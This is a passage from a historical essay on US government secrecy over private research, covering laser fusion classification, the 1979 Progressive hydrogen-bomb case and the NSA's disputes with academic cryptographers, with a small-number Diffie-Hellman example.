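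Officials had doubts about their thresholds from the start. In November 1970 the Commission's secretary circulated a draft letter asking a panel of advisers whether limits based on energy and time were practical, and whether another dividing line would be better (McCool 1970, *Laser Classification Panel*). According to the letter, American scientists outside the Commission's programme and some foreign scientists were doing extensive work on laser fusion, and some researchers were following the same paths as weapons designers. The Commission would have to tell private citizens that their research might be Restricted Data.

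### Keith Brueckner and KMS Fusion

One of these citizens was Keith Brueckner, a theoretical physicist at the University of California, San Diego. The Atomic Energy Commission sent him to a fusion conference in Novosibirsk in 1968, where he found that other groups were using lasers only to heat fuel. He recalled in *Interview of Keith Brueckner* (Wellerstein, 2008) that he then ran a computer model of laser light striking a ball of fuel, and was surprised when the ball imploded and produced large numbers of neutrons. He took the idea to Keeve Siegel, a physicist and entrepreneur who ran KMS Industries.

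In October 1969 Brueckner told the government what he had found, and officials ordered him and Siegel to stop work. Scienceline's *The twisted tale of laser fusion* (2015), which reports on a lecture by Wellerstein, states that officials later threatened Brueckner with jail and that Siegel complained to the newspapers that the government was silencing his company. Brueckner remembered the Commission as strict but fair, and thought it had delayed him by only a few months. Wellerstein noted that the letters from the time give a different impression.

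The Commission suspected that Brueckner was profiting from government secrets. He had consulted for Los Alamos in 1953 and knew how the hydrogen bomb worked. Livermore had also started before him. *Laser Fusion*, Kidder's history of the laboratory's programme, dates its beginning to 1962, and Scienceline reports that the Livermore physicist John Nuckolls had been working on indirect drive since 1960. James Tuck, a physicist at Los Alamos, accused Brueckner of stealing the idea. Brueckner denied this and said he had not known of the secret work, but he accepted that his knowledge of the bomb had probably influenced his designs.

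Both sides may have been right. Brueckner could have reached the idea through his own calculations but recognised its importance because of what he had learned at Los Alamos. Wellerstein said in his lecture that knowledge "walks around with people". No rule about documents could have settled who owned this idea, and a strict ban on using anything Brueckner had learned would have kept one of the country's best-qualified physicists out of the field.

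Glenn Seaborg, the Commission's chairman, eventually allowed the work under a contract that gave the company access to secrets but no money. The new company, KMS Fusion, set up a laboratory in Ann Arbor, Michigan, with about 40 scientists. Papers in Brueckner's archive suggest that all of them had to be American citizens and that nobody who had worked on military lasers could join, though he did not remember these conditions.

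KMS's main grievance came in 1972. In May the government let Nuckolls speak about laser fusion at a public conference, and the *Nature* paper by Nuckolls and his colleagues followed in September. Brueckner was upset because the paper contained things he had left out of his own papers on the understanding that they were secret. KMS also lost much of its advantage over competitors. The Commission decided what KMS could publish while funding its main rivals at Livermore and Los Alamos, which found it easier to have their ideas declassified. Even if officials acted in good faith, this arrangement gave private investors good reason to avoid the field.

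But secrecy did not cause the company's failure. In 1974 KMS reported neutrons from its imploded capsules, but it could not ignite them. KMS had assumed almost perfectly even compression in its computer models. Brueckner had expected about a kilojoule of laser energy to be enough, but later said this was wrong by a factor of a thousand. He left in 1974. Siegel suffered a fatal stroke the next year while asking a congressional committee for support. Access to more secrets might have helped KMS recognise the problem sooner, but the government's programme had also been too optimistic about small lasers at first. By 1990 KMS Fusion was making targets for the government.

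### Rochester, Osaka and the missing dimensions

The rules of 1970 also affected Moshe Lubin, who was researching laser fusion at the University of Rochester. In May 1971, McCool circulated a memorandum by the Commission's director of classification on the laser classification panel's preliminary advice (McCool, *Laser Classification Panel*, 1971). The panel favoured loosening the rules, which would have freed Lubin's research, much of the work at KMS and most of what the weapons laboratories had done on laser fusion. The laboratories and the Defense Department warned against this.

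According to the memorandum, Lubin said the rules curtailed "to some extent" the work he wanted to do, but he did not strongly object. This is weak evidence that the harm was small, because it is an official's summary of what a researcher told the agency that regulated him. Opinion inside Livermore was also divided. Its director, Michael May, suggested the panel consider whether releasing the technology might serve the country better, since declassification would probably encourage at least as much research in the United States as abroad.

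The Commission and its successors relaxed the rules over the next two decades. According to the Fusion Policy Advisory Committee's *Final Report* (1990), only parts of indirect drive were still classified, and people without clearances tended to overestimate how much was. Because direct drive was not classified, Rochester could build a strong programme in it. The National Research Council called the programme productive, inventive and cost effective, and valued it as a link to research in other countries.

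Americans could usually publish their experimental results but not a full description of the target. *Renewable Energy Groups Covet Fusion's Budget*, a newsletter from the pro-fusion group Fusion Power Associates, reports that the government refused to release the dimensions and other physical details of the fuel capsules. Japanese researchers, whose main laser fusion laboratory was at Osaka University, had published such details for years. American scientists could not discuss theirs with foreigners or with Americans who lacked the right clearance. In several cases the Department of Energy also barred them from attending international conferences.

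Withholding the dimensions made the published results much less useful. A physicist who does not know the size and structure of a capsule cannot repeat the experiment or check the reported result with an independent calculation. Foreign groups could still learn roughly how well the American experiments had worked, so they knew that the approach was worth pursuing.

Comparing direct and indirect drive does not isolate the effect of openness, even though direct drive was largely open while indirect drive was partly secret in the same country at the same time. The two approaches pose different physical problems, and their budgets were very different. The advisory committee put the 1991 budget at about $95 million for Livermore, which worked mainly on indirect drive, and $30 million for Rochester.

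### The reviews of 1990

The National Research Council's review, led by Steven Koonin of the California Institute of Technology, contains the clearest official statement of how secrecy harmed research. Its committee accepted that some classification was needed to hinder the spread of nuclear weapons. It found that secrecy beyond that level reduced the number and variety of people who could contribute to research on targets or criticise it, and that this was "already limiting progress" in both defence and energy research. The committee recommended a panel to review the rules and schedule further releases.

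The finding carries some weight because these reviewers were not hostile to weapons research and wanted inertial confinement to remain mainly a defence programme. But they gave no example of a discovery that secrecy had delayed and no estimate of the time lost. They also blamed inadequate funding for many of the programme's difficulties and thought the programme still attracted extremely able scientists.

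The Fusion Policy Advisory Committee reached a similar conclusion that month and described the loss of outside critics in almost the same words. The two reports should not count as independent evidence, because three people, including a former president of the University of Rochester, sat on both committees. The advisory committee added that public misunderstanding was the most important drawback of unnecessary secrecy, because people would not trust a fusion power plant if they could not find out what went into its targets. It considered the need for guards and secure buildings by far the smallest drawback.

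Secrecy also kept outsiders from checking some of the best evidence that inertial confinement could work. During the 1980s, the weapons laboratories used radiation from underground nuclear explosions to test fuel capsules. The advisory committee wrote that these classified experiments had resolved fundamental doubts about the approach's feasibility. The National Research Council also relied on them in recommending planning for a laser costing less than $400 million, which it thought could ignite a capsule by the end of the decade.

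Ignition took much longer than forecast. In December 2022, Livermore's National Ignition Facility, a far larger laser than those available in 1990, first produced more fusion energy than its beams delivered to the target. Open criticism might have made the forecast more cautious, but the reviewers had already publicly identified the main uncertainties, including uneven compression and the way laser light interacts with plasma. These problems remained difficult for decades after most of the secrecy ended.

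### The decision of December 1993

The Department of Energy took more than three years to complete the declassification review. Fusion Power Associates reported that the department's classification officials had been willing to relax the rules for years, but the State Department's nuclear non-proliferation office had resisted. A staff member at the National Security Council then held up the decision for another year. An Energy Department spokesperson called it the most contentious classification issue since the programme began.

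On December 7, 1993, Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary announced the release as part of a wider effort to open the department's files. In *Openness*, O'Leary (1993) said that American scientists would now be able to share data with European colleagues who had not faced the same restrictions. She added that Edward Teller, who had helped develop the hydrogen bomb, had written to her repeatedly in favour of release. Physics Today's *Veil of Secrecy is Lifted from Parts of Livermore's Laser Fusion Program* (1994) reported that the department also had a more practical reason, which was that researchers abroad were publishing work that in many cases duplicated earlier, secret American results.

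By then secrecy was denying American scientists credit for their discoveries while protecting less and less. Some of the American data may still have been worth protecting, because Livermore had by far the most powerful laser and could study conditions foreign groups could not reach. Defenders of secrecy could also argue that a partial foreign result is less useful to a weapons programme than a complete and trustworthy American one. This argument was much weaker for capsule designs like those the Japanese had already published in detail.

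The Department of Energy released most details of the capsules but kept the underground experiments secret. It also withheld LASNEX, the computer program that American scientists used to design experiments and interpret the results. The department explained in its 1997 review that information from nuclear explosions is unusually easy to protect, because few other scientists can do the experiments. A program is also more directly useful than a published measurement, since anyone who has it can apply it to new designs.

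Nobody established how much research had been released. The department claimed that 70 per cent of inertial fusion research had been classified and that only 20 per cent still was. O'Leary said she had released 80 per cent of the information and withheld the rest because it might help a country or group seeking nuclear weapons. Stephen Dean, the president of Fusion Power Associates, called the 70 per cent figure a "gross exaggeration" and thought the department had also overestimated the amount it released. None of them explained how to measure a percentage of research, so the figures are of little use for judging how much secrecy had hindered research or how much declassification helped.

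### Stars, supernovas and weapons

The decision delighted American scientists, and researchers in Japan, Germany and elsewhere soon received more detailed accounts of the Livermore experiments. In March 1994 scientists from around the world met in Berkeley to discuss how they could use the planned National Ignition Facility. That October a Livermore manager told the Los Angeles Times (1994) that the facility's laser would also be used for a broad range of unclassified research, including work on the forces that power stars and supernovas.

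Weapons scientists were already using Livermore's older laser to measure how hot, dense matter absorbs radiation and responds to pressure. Astrophysicists had good reason to be interested in these measurements because the same properties determine how energy moves through a star. Declassification made it easier for astronomers to join such experiments and to explain fully how they had prepared a target.

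It is uncertain how much astronomers gained from openness, because the laser's funding also depended on other factors. The United States stopped testing nuclear weapons underground in 1992, which made laboratory experiments much more valuable to the weapons programme, as the National Research Council had predicted two years earlier. If testing had continued, astronomers might have been free to discuss the new laser but had no such machine to use. Openness probably helped them use a facility that the government wanted mainly for other reasons.

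### The remaining limits

The government has since released more, one topic at a time. In *Declassification Determination*, Moury, an associate under secretary at the Department of Energy, later declassified LASNEX results for unclassified targets, except for data covered by other rules. Scientists can therefore publish the program's predictions for an open design. The decision does not release the program itself, and its wording implies that some targets are still classified.

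Old documents can remain unavailable long after officials declassify a subject, because someone has to review each one. Teller wrote the paper "Fusion by Inertial Confinement" in 1978. The Black Vault's *Declassified 1978 Edward Teller Document Sheds Light on Early Fusion Research* reports that the department released it only in response to a freedom of information request. The website published its report in December 2023, 30 years after O'Leary's announcement.

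The born secret rule that applied to Brueckner is also still in force. The Department of Energy (2018) confirmed its authority over Restricted Data across the whole government when it revised its regulations. The regulations let members of the public request declassification and appeal a refusal. A company that developed a laser fusion target resembling a protected weapon concept could still find that it had produced classified information.

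Several private companies are trying to build laser fusion power plants. Their most obvious problems are open engineering questions that the reviewers raised in 1990. A power plant needs an efficient laser or particle beam that can fire several times a second, and targets cheap enough to destroy at that rate. Classification could become a bigger problem if the best target used protected information. A company using that target would need permission to share its design with suppliers and foreign partners, and local residents might have to accept a plant whose fuel capsules they were not allowed to know about.

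## The Progressive case of 1979 tests the born secret doctrine

The companies whose laser work fell under the born secret rule needed clearances, contracts or licences from the government, so they had good reason to negotiate with it rather than sue. By the 1970s, people who needed nothing from the government were also writing about nuclear weapons, and some of them wanted to show that information the government treated as secret no longer was.

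### The student who designed a bomb on paper

In 1976 John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, wrote a paper on designing an atomic bomb from public sources. His adviser, the physicist Freeman Dyson, agreed to help on the condition that he supply no classified information. Phillips hoped to show that plutonium needed better guards because an average physics student could work out the design of a bomb. Dyson gave him an A, and later wrote that the design was too sketchy to tell whether it would explode, but that he was frightened by how quickly Phillips had gathered the information.

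Before the Progressive case, the government already had reason to expect that outsiders could work out a weapon design from public information. Between 1964 and 1967, the Livermore weapons laboratory paid three young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from unclassified sources, and its experts apparently found the result credible.

TIME reports that the government classified Phillips's paper. Zhang and Henderson, in *AI “Born Secret”?*, an essay on the Atomic Energy Act, repeat this and add that the government made the paper illegal to distribute. The claim is probably false. Dyson took the paper out of circulation himself, and neither the FBI nor any other agency seized it. Lange, in *Rally 'Round the Cannon*, a column for Princeton alumni, doesn't mention the paper being classified and describes Phillips and Dyson gladly taking the story to the press. TIME also reports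 that Pakistani agents tried to kidnap Phillips, but Lange writes that they called to ask for a copy and he politely refused.

The born secret rule may have caused the confusion. If the paper contained Restricted Data, someone could call it classified even though the government does not seem to have acted on it.

### Howard Morland's article

In 1978 the editors of The Progressive, a left-leaning political monthly in Madison, Wisconsin, asked the freelance writer Howard Morland for an article on nuclear secrecy. *Born Secret* (DeVolpi, Marsh and colleagues, 1981), written by four physicists at Argonne National Laboratory, a government-funded laboratory that does not design weapons, describes his research. Morland had taken only a few science courses in college. He spent six months reading, visiting weapons plants and museums, searching the Congressional Record and questioning officials and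 scientists, then wrote an account of how he believed a hydrogen bomb worked.

In February 1979 the managing editor, Samuel Day, sent the draft to the four physicists, Alexander DeVolpi, Gerald Marsh, Theodore Postol and George Stanford. The physicists had no secret knowledge of hydrogen bombs. They found serious errors, a couple of plausible ideas that were new to them, and none of the numbers that a real weapon would require. Most of them thought publication would do no harm, but Stanford worried that making the bomb less mysterious might tempt someone to start a programme. They agreed that Morland could have made his case against secrecy with much less detail. Day disagreed, because he thought the mystique mainly served to keep the public out of decisions about the arms race.

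Another copy reached George Rathjens, a political scientist at MIT, who urged the editors not to print the article and then gave it to the Department of Energy. On February 27 the editors delivered a copy to the department themselves and asked it to verify the article's accuracy.

Officials had usually followed a "no comment" policy towards outsiders since the 1940s, because any objection would confirm a guess, as Bradbury had warned over the Philadelphia manuscript (Wellerstein, 2015, *H-bomb headaches*). This time, they told the editors that a significant part of the article was Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite it. The magazine refused. On March 7 its lawyer said it would publish unless a court stopped it, and the government sued the next day.

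### Judge Warren's injunction

The case went to Robert Warren, a federal judge in Milwaukee, who issued a temporary order on March 9 and a preliminary injunction on March 26, to last until the court reached a final decision. To get the injunction, the government had to show that it was likely to win and would otherwise suffer irreparable harm. It also had to overcome the strong presumption in American law against prior restraint. In 1971 the Supreme Court had refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of American policy in Vietnam.

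Both sides submitted affidavits. For the government, the Secretaries of State and Defense warned that publication would help spread hydrogen bombs. Hans Bethe, a physicist who had been closely involved in secret weapons work, swore that the public literature did not contain the concepts Morland described. For the magazine, Postol traced ideas that the government considered secret to published sources, including a 1950 article by Bethe himself. Day also collected affidavits from more than half a dozen scientists, including Hugh DeWitt and Ray Kidder of Livermore. Kidder had once had extensive responsibility for designing hydrogen bombs.

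DeVolpi and his colleagues complained that many people who gave affidavits had not read the article, and many who had were not qualified to judge it. The American Civil Liberties Union suggested an independent panel of experts. Warren declined because he thought a panel would only add to the opinions he already had.

In *United States v. Progressive, Inc*, Warren (1979) conceded that Morland's article was probably not a do-it-yourself guide, since only a country with advanced industry and skilled scientists could build the weapon. But he thought it might help "a medium size nation" avoid failed approaches and build one sooner. He distinguished the Pentagon Papers case because those documents were historical, the government had shown little more than possible embarrassment from their publication, and no specific statute had covered them. He compared the article to a wartime report of troop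 movements, which the Supreme Court had said in 1931 that a government could suppress.

Warren seems to have given most weight to the difference between the two possible mistakes. Wrongly stopping the article would seriously infringe freedom of the press, but a later court could correct that mistake, whereas wrongly allowing it "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all". He also saw no plausible reason why the public needed the technical details to debate nuclear policy.

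This comparison gives little weight to how likely the disaster is. A judge who weighs even a remote chance of annihilation against a delay to a magazine article will always rule against the magazine. Warren found that publication would cause direct and immediate harm, but the evidence he described showed only that it "could" speed up another country's work.

Judge Warren was plainly uneasy about the result. Before issuing the injunction, he gave both sides a few hours to accept mediation by two weapons scientists, two media representatives and a lawyer or retired judge. The idea came from the Federation of American Scientists, which warned that similar conflicts could arise over other technologies, such as recombinant DNA. The offer failed, and he issued what he believed was the first injunction of its kind in American history.

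### How public facts can add up to a secret

The government claimed that Morland had revealed some concepts that nobody had published before. But it also argued that an article could be secret even if the facts in it were public. Warren's account of this compilation argument can be set out in five steps:

1. The Atomic Energy Act covers all data on the design of nuclear weapons, whoever produces them.
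2. The fact that information has appeared somewhere does not settle whether publishing it again is harmless. A court has to compare the practical effect of the new publication with that of the old ones.
3. Combining scattered facts takes skill. The author has to recognise which ones matter, ask the right questions and make the right guesses, and readers then get the result without doing this work.
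4. A correct combination could save another country time in developing a hydrogen bomb.
5. A new combination of public facts can therefore be Restricted Data, and a court can stop its publication.

Warren used French work on chain reactions in the late 1930s to illustrate the value of a missing idea. The Paris group had left something out of an equation that looks elementary in hindsight, and no physicist noticed for about a year.

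DeVolpi and his colleagues accepted that secrecy could slow the spread of nuclear weapons, and they did not want to abolish classification. Their main objection was that the people who could use Morland's article did not need it. Any competent group of physicists assigned to the problem would think of the same ideas, and a country that started from the article would still need a development programme costing billions of dollars. They concluded that there was no security reason to apply the Act to information deduced from public sources.

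The physicists also argued that an outsider's guess is worth very little until someone with access to the secrets confirms it. Another government could not have told which parts of Morland's article were right, but by suing, American officials publicly confirmed that he was essentially correct. The physicists complained about this in a letter to Senator John Glenn. His committee sent the letter to the Department of Energy for comment, and the department classified it.

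The government's best answer is that delay has value even when a secret cannot last. Warren pointed out that only five countries had a hydrogen bomb 26 years after the first American test. A foreign team might have found the ideas eventually but wasted years on others first. A clear account could help it choose between several plausible designs, and might help even without official confirmation, because a team that knows what to test can check an idea for itself.

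This answer is strongest for an idea that is both new and difficult, and weaker for a compilation like this one, which an amateur had assembled in six months. Warren's count of countries is also weak evidence about secrecy because, as DeVolpi and his colleagues noted, ordinary atomic bombs were destructive enough for any military purpose most small countries might have.

The compilation argument would also be hard to limit to magazines. Combining published facts is a normal part of research and the main purpose of a review article or textbook. A researcher working near a restricted subject could check that every source was public and still not know whether her conclusion was secret.

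### The government withdraws

Many newspapers were reluctant to support the magazine at first. The Progressive's *Wrestling with Leviathan* quotes a description of the magazine's case as "a real First Amendment loser", meaning one likely to set a bad precedent for everyone. On March 11, the *New York Times* called a week or two of restraint tolerable, but two weeks later it said the government had failed to prove its case.

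The defence then gained much better evidence when a 1956 progress report on nuclear weapons, which the government had declassified by mistake, turned up on open library shelves. The magazine's lawyers argued that this and other public material made the injunction pointless. Warren refused to lift it, and neither the appeals court nor the Supreme Court would speed up the appeal. Government lawyers meanwhile began to argue that the First Amendment does not protect technical information. The *Chicago Tribune* warned that scientists should find this especially troubling. The government's argument would have given a physics paper less protection than a political essay about the same weapon.

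Charles Hansen, a computer programmer in California, brought about the end of the case. He had run a contest to design a hydrogen bomb from public information, which would be won by the first entrant whose design the Department of Energy classified. Hansen had not seen Morland's account of the bomb, but he gave his own in a letter to Senator Charles Percy. The department classified the letter and obtained an order against a student newspaper in Berkeley that planned to print it. On September 16, a few days after the appeal hearing, the *Madison Press Connection* published the letter instead.

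The government dropped its case, saying the secret was now out. Wellerstein considers this an obvious attempt to avoid losing in the appeals court. DeVolpi and colleagues also thought the letter had given officials a way to withdraw without endangering the born secret doctrine. The timing supports these interpretations, although the letter did make an injunction against one magazine much less useful. The Progressive published Morland's article in November, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.)*.

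The restraint lasted about six months and cost the defendants some $250,000 in legal fees. The case also affected scientists who took part. In September 1979 the press reported that officials suspected researchers at Argonne and Livermore of leaking secrets, and the Justice Department took a year to announce that it would prosecute no one. The suspicion could easily have deterred other physicists from testifying. However, the four Argonne authors wrote that neither their laboratory nor the Department of Energy had pressed them to keep quiet, and that the department had cleared two of them to help the defence.

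### What the courts left open

No appeals court has ruled on the born secret doctrine. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit's *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979) consists only of a notice, dated October 1, that the appeal was dismissed. Warren's injunction therefore remains the only judgment in the case on whether the government may stop a private author from publishing his own nuclear research. Warren left open the hardest version of that question, whether a compilation made entirely of public facts could be secret, because he found that Morland's article contained concepts missing from the public literature.

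Zhang and Henderson note that the ruling does not bind other courts, but they think a judge could well follow it, and that the Act could still cover information compiled from public sources. In their reading, once Warren had found the information dangerous, he largely took it for granted that the case met the Act's condition that an author must intend harm or have reason to expect it. If other judges did the same, a well-meaning researcher would lose most of the protection this condition seems to offer. The essay is mainly about whether an AI model could be born secret, and it does not analyze how a court would now apply the First Amendment.

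Others doubt that the doctrine would survive. DeVolpi and his colleagues thought it far from clear that the Constitution allowed the government to classify private work, and Wellerstein writes that the government's position looked increasingly shaky as the appeal went on. A court today would probably be most sympathetic to the government if a private author had found something specific that no public source contained. It would have much less reason to suppress a compilation that an amateur could repeat.

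The government has rarely tested the doctrine. Its best-known later use of it on private work was the SILEX finding of 2001, which the company had its own reasons to accept. In 2015 the Department of Energy told Kenneth Ford, a physicist who had worked on the hydrogen bomb in the 1950s, to remove about a tenth of his history of the project. Ford refused and published the book anyway. Wellerstein saw nothing in it that he thought was still secret. He thought officials could technically prosecute Ford but would not, because a trial would embarrass them and probably release more information.

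Ford's case did not test the born secret doctrine, because he had held a clearance and agreed to let the government review his writing. There is also a better reason to restrict insiders than outsiders, because readers can take an insider's words as a clue to what the secret laboratories have found, while an outsider can only offer an opinion. In 1950 the Atomic Energy Commission deleted a basic point from Bethe's article in *Scientific American*, although the magazine had printed the same point a month earlier in an article by Louis Ridenour, a physicist with no connection to weapons work. Morland was also an outsider, but the government's lawsuit seemed to confirm his article, which is partly why it became the standard public account of the hydrogen bomb.

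## Academic cryptographers and the National Security Agency, 1975 to 1989

When Judge Warren stopped The Progressive's article in March 1979, he could rely on a statute that made nuclear weapon designs secret from the start, but no such statute covered cryptography. The National Security Agency (NSA) had kept the most advanced work on ciphers inside the government, and until the 1970s few people outside tried to compete. Then computer scientists at a few universities took up the subject, and the agency had to find a way to restrain people who had never held a clearance or read a secret document.

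### Why academics took up cryptography

Banks and companies had begun to send valuable data between computers and needed ciphers to protect it. In 1975 the National Bureau of Standards, which set technical standards for federal agencies, proposed a cipher from IBM as the Data Encryption Standard, or DES. The government adopted it in 1977 for sensitive but unclassified data. Because the bureau published the design, academics had a serious modern cipher to study and attack.

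Many academic cryptographers distrusted the Data Encryption Standard (DES). IBM's original version had a 128-bit key, but DES had only a 56-bit one, and the NSA had helped with the revision. Critics argued that someone with about $9 million could break the cipher, and some suspected that the agency had hidden a trap door in it. A congressional review concluded that IBM had made the changes freely. However, according to a declassified NSA history, the agency wanted a 48-bit key, IBM offered 64 bits, and they settled on 56. The same history says that the NSA strengthened the design against every attack except trying all the keys. The critics were right to suspect that the agency had influenced the key length, but they could not evaluate the other changes because the reasons for them were secret.

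In November 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published "New Directions in Cryptography", which showed how two strangers could agree on a secret key over a tapped line. The next year Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) devised RSA, a cipher with one public key and one private key. Its security depends on how hard it is to recover two large prime numbers from their product. Diffie and Landau (2000), in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, recall that the Data Encryption Standard (DES) and the public-key work set off "an explosion of papers, books, and conferences".

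### A key exchange with small numbers

Diffie and Hellman's method uses the remainders left by division. Suppose Alice and Bob agree openly on a prime number, 23, and a base, 5. An eavesdropper may know both.

1. Alice secretly chooses 3. She works out 5³ = 125, divides by 23 and sends Bob the remainder, 10.
2. Bob secretly chooses 7. He works out 5⁷ = 78,125, divides by 23 and sends Alice the remainder, 17.
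3. Alice raises Bob's number to her secret power. 17³ is 4,913, which leaves a remainder of 14.
4. Bob raises Alice's number to his secret power. 10⁷ is 10,000,000, which also leaves 14.

Both now have the number 14, which neither of them sent. The method works because applying the two powers in either order gives the same result. Since 3 × 7 = 21, each has found the remainder of 5²¹. In general, with a prime *p*, a base *g* and secret numbers *a* and *b*, both arrive at the remainder of *g*^(*ab*) after division by *p*.

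The eavesdropper has seen 23, 5, 10 and 17. To get 14 she must find which power of 5 leaves a remainder of 10, which she can do here by trying all 22 possibilities. If the prime has several hundred digits, Alice and Bob's computers can still calculate the shared number in a fraction of a second, but nobody has published a practical way for an ordinary computer to find the power. Alice and Bob can then use the shared number as the key to a conventional cipher such as DES. The exchange does not prove to Alice that she is talking to Bob. For that, Diffie and Hellman proposed digital signatures, which let anyone check who wrote a message.

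### Joseph Meyer's letter

In July 1977 the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) received a letter from a member, Joseph Meyer, about a cryptography symposium the institute was planning in Ithaca, New York. Meyer warned that ciphers counted as munitions and that speakers might need government approval under the arms-export rules. He gave only his home address, but a journalist at *Science* soon found out that he worked for the NSA.

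*Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*, Mitchel Wallerstein's 1982 case study for the National Academy of Sciences, notes that a Senate committee found Meyer had acted on his own initiative. The NSA's historians agree but add that he had been promoting the same idea inside the agency, where it was one of several under consideration. His legal argument was doubtful because the rules exempted information that was already public.

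The IEEE held the symposium and the government took no action, but the letter still changed how people behaved. On the advice of Stanford's lawyers, Hellman presented his graduate students' work himself while the students stood silently beside him, according to SciLogs' *The Professor vs. the NSA*. The idea was that a university would defend a professor more readily than a student. The results came out on time, so the direct harm to the field was small, but researchers without a large university to support them might have taken the warning more seriously.

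### Secrecy orders and research grants

Patent law gave the government a stronger means of control. In October 1977 a foundation linked to the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee applied for a patent on an encryption device that George Davida, a computer scientist there, had invented. Six months later the patent office imposed a secrecy order on Davida. The order gave no reasons or end date and did not mention the right of appeal that the law provided. Carl Nicolai and his colleagues in Seattle received a similar order for a cheap voice scrambler that they planned to sell.

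Both groups protested, and the press covered the cases widely. The office lifted Davida's order in June 1978 and the Seattle order in October. These inventors lost only months, but publicity helped them. An inventor who quietly obeyed would have left no such record.

The NSA also tried to influence research through the grants that funded it. In 1977 NSA officials visited the National Science Foundation (NSF), which was paying for much of the new work. John Pasta, who ran the NSF's computing division, was willing to send cryptography proposals to the NSA for comment but refused to give it control over grants. The NSF also told the NSA that it would not accept objections without reasons.

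Reviewing proposals was a poor way to find dangerous results. The NSA had already read the proposal for the research that produced RSA and returned it without comment, because the wording was so general that nobody saw where the work might lead.

In the summer of 1980, Admiral Bobby Ray Inman, director of the NSA, wrote to the NSF that publishing the likely results of two new proposals, by Adleman and Rivest, would seriously harm national security. He suggested that both men seek NSA funding instead. According to the National Research Council, the White House settled the wider dispute by letting both agencies fund cryptography research.

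Adleman got his NSF grant that December, with a new requirement to report any result that might need classification and, if the foundation wanted to review it, delay publication for up to 60 days. MIT rejected this wording for Rivest's grant. It already sent its cryptography papers to the NSA and other experts at the same time, and it thought the clause conflicted with its own policy. Rivest received his grant, with different wording, in September 1981, more than a year after Inman's letter.

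An executive order of April 1982 also required grant holders to protect any information of their own that they believed should be classified. A mathematician without a clearance would have had to guess which of her theorems the government already considered secret.

### Admiral Inman's case for limits

Inman became director at almost the same time that Meyer sent his letter. He first sought legislation, and the agency's lawyers drafted a bill to create a board that could block the publication of sensitive cryptographic material for up to five years, with prison sentences of up to five years for violators. Diffie and Landau describe the aim as the same "born classified" control that the government claimed over atomic energy. The draft did not become law. Both Congress and the Carter White House wanted fewer Pentagon restrictions on business, and Inman doubted that the bill could pass.

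In January 1979 the director of the NSA argued his case in the first public speech by anyone in that post. He pointed out that the agency would not still be intercepting foreign messages "if it did not at least occasionally enjoy some cryptanalytic successes". Such successes depend on foreign governments continuing to use weak ciphers that they believe are strong. A published paper could give them a better cipher or just show them that their own was vulnerable. Either way, the United States might suddenly lose a source of intelligence and be unable to recover it.

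American codes were also at risk. Mitchel Wallerstein reports that in 1982 the government was still using some equipment dating from soon after the Second World War, and that the NSA was designing codes to last until 2030. Its engineers often extended a machine's life by modifying it slightly. Publishing the ideas behind a new machine might therefore expose thousands of older ones that the government could not quickly replace.

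The agency could not prove any of this in public, because naming a foreign cipher that a paper endangered would have warned the cipher's users. The lack of published evidence of harm is therefore weak evidence that harm was unlikely. Inman asked for less than his critics feared. He wanted academics and officials to discuss the problem, and the government to impose restrictions only in the most difficult cases.

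His argument has a serious weakness: an agency could use it to defend almost any restriction, since outsiders can never check the claim. It also leaves out the people strong open ciphers would protect. Mitchel Wallerstein observed that criminals or foreign agents could tamper with the electronic records American business was coming to depend on, and that too much secrecy about cryptography could damage national security. Some NSA officials opposed a campaign for controls because any public discussion would make foreign governments more careful about their codes.

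*An Early History of the Crypto Wars* (Sean, 2015) quotes Inman as later saying that he should have worried less about lost intelligence and should have asked how soon the new systems would be available.

### Voluntary review

Admiral Inman changed his approach after a visit to Berkeley. For an hour he and a hostile group of professors made no progress. Then the vice chancellor, Michael Heyman, asked his colleagues what they would do if Inman was telling the truth. They suggested finding a mediator that both sides trusted. The American Council on Education, an association of universities, agreed to form a study group, and the NSF paid for it.

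The group had nine members, including Hellman, Davida and the NSA's chief lawyer. They considered making review compulsory but decided against it, partly because they had no clearances and could not judge how much secrecy the agency needed. They also thought researchers were more likely to cooperate with a voluntary scheme.

In 1981 the Public Cryptography Study Group recommended a trial in which authors would send papers to the NSA when they submitted them to journals. (The National Research Council dates the scheme to 1980, the year the group first met.) The agency would reply promptly and explain any request for changes as far as it could. An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five. The NSA's director would choose two members and the president's science adviser the other three. Even then, the author and the journal could ignore the advice.

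Hellman, who had been one of the agency's fiercest critics, voted for the plan. Davida, the only member to oppose it, argued that nobody could reliably separate basic research from knowledge usable in a real system, and that a voluntary scheme might lead to a compulsory one.

By the time of Mitchel Wallerstein's 1982 study, the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers, objected to two, and settled both cases with the authors. Wallerstein estimated that the field produced fewer than 100 papers a year, so authors were submitting a sizeable share of their work, but clearly not all of it. The scheme was still running in 1996. The NSA had requested few changes by then, though the National Research Council gave no total. Davida's fear that review would become compulsory had not come true.

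The NSA's restraint does not show that the scheme protected much. Agency officials worried most about a "blockbuster", a single paper with a radical breakthrough, which its author might not submit under a voluntary system. They also disliked that a journal's referees would see a dangerous paper as soon as the NSA did.

The scheme was between the NSA and the academics, so other parts of the government could still act on their own. In 1987 the patent office imposed a secrecy order on an identification method by Shamir and Amos Fiat, of the Weizmann Institute in Israel. The method lets a person prove that she knows a secret without revealing it, which is useful for passwords and smart cards. Fiat and Shamir had presented it at an open conference in California the year before, so cryptographers in many countries already knew it. This time the NSA helped get the order lifted, and Shamir thanked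 it. By then the agency had an interest in keeping academics willing to cooperate, and the order threatened that for no benefit.

### How far ahead the secret agencies were

In December 1997 the British government revealed that mathematicians at GCHQ, its counterpart to the NSA, had discovered public-key cryptography before the Americans. IBM had made a similar disclosure in 1994 about differential cryptanalysis, a way of attacking ciphers. Because of these disclosures, historians can date several discoveries in both secret and open research.

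| Discovery | In secret | In the open | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption without a shared secret key | 1970, James Ellis, GCHQ | 1976, Diffie and Hellman | 6 years |
| The cipher now called RSA | 1973, Clifford Cocks, GCHQ | 1977, Rivest, Shamir and Adleman | 4 years |
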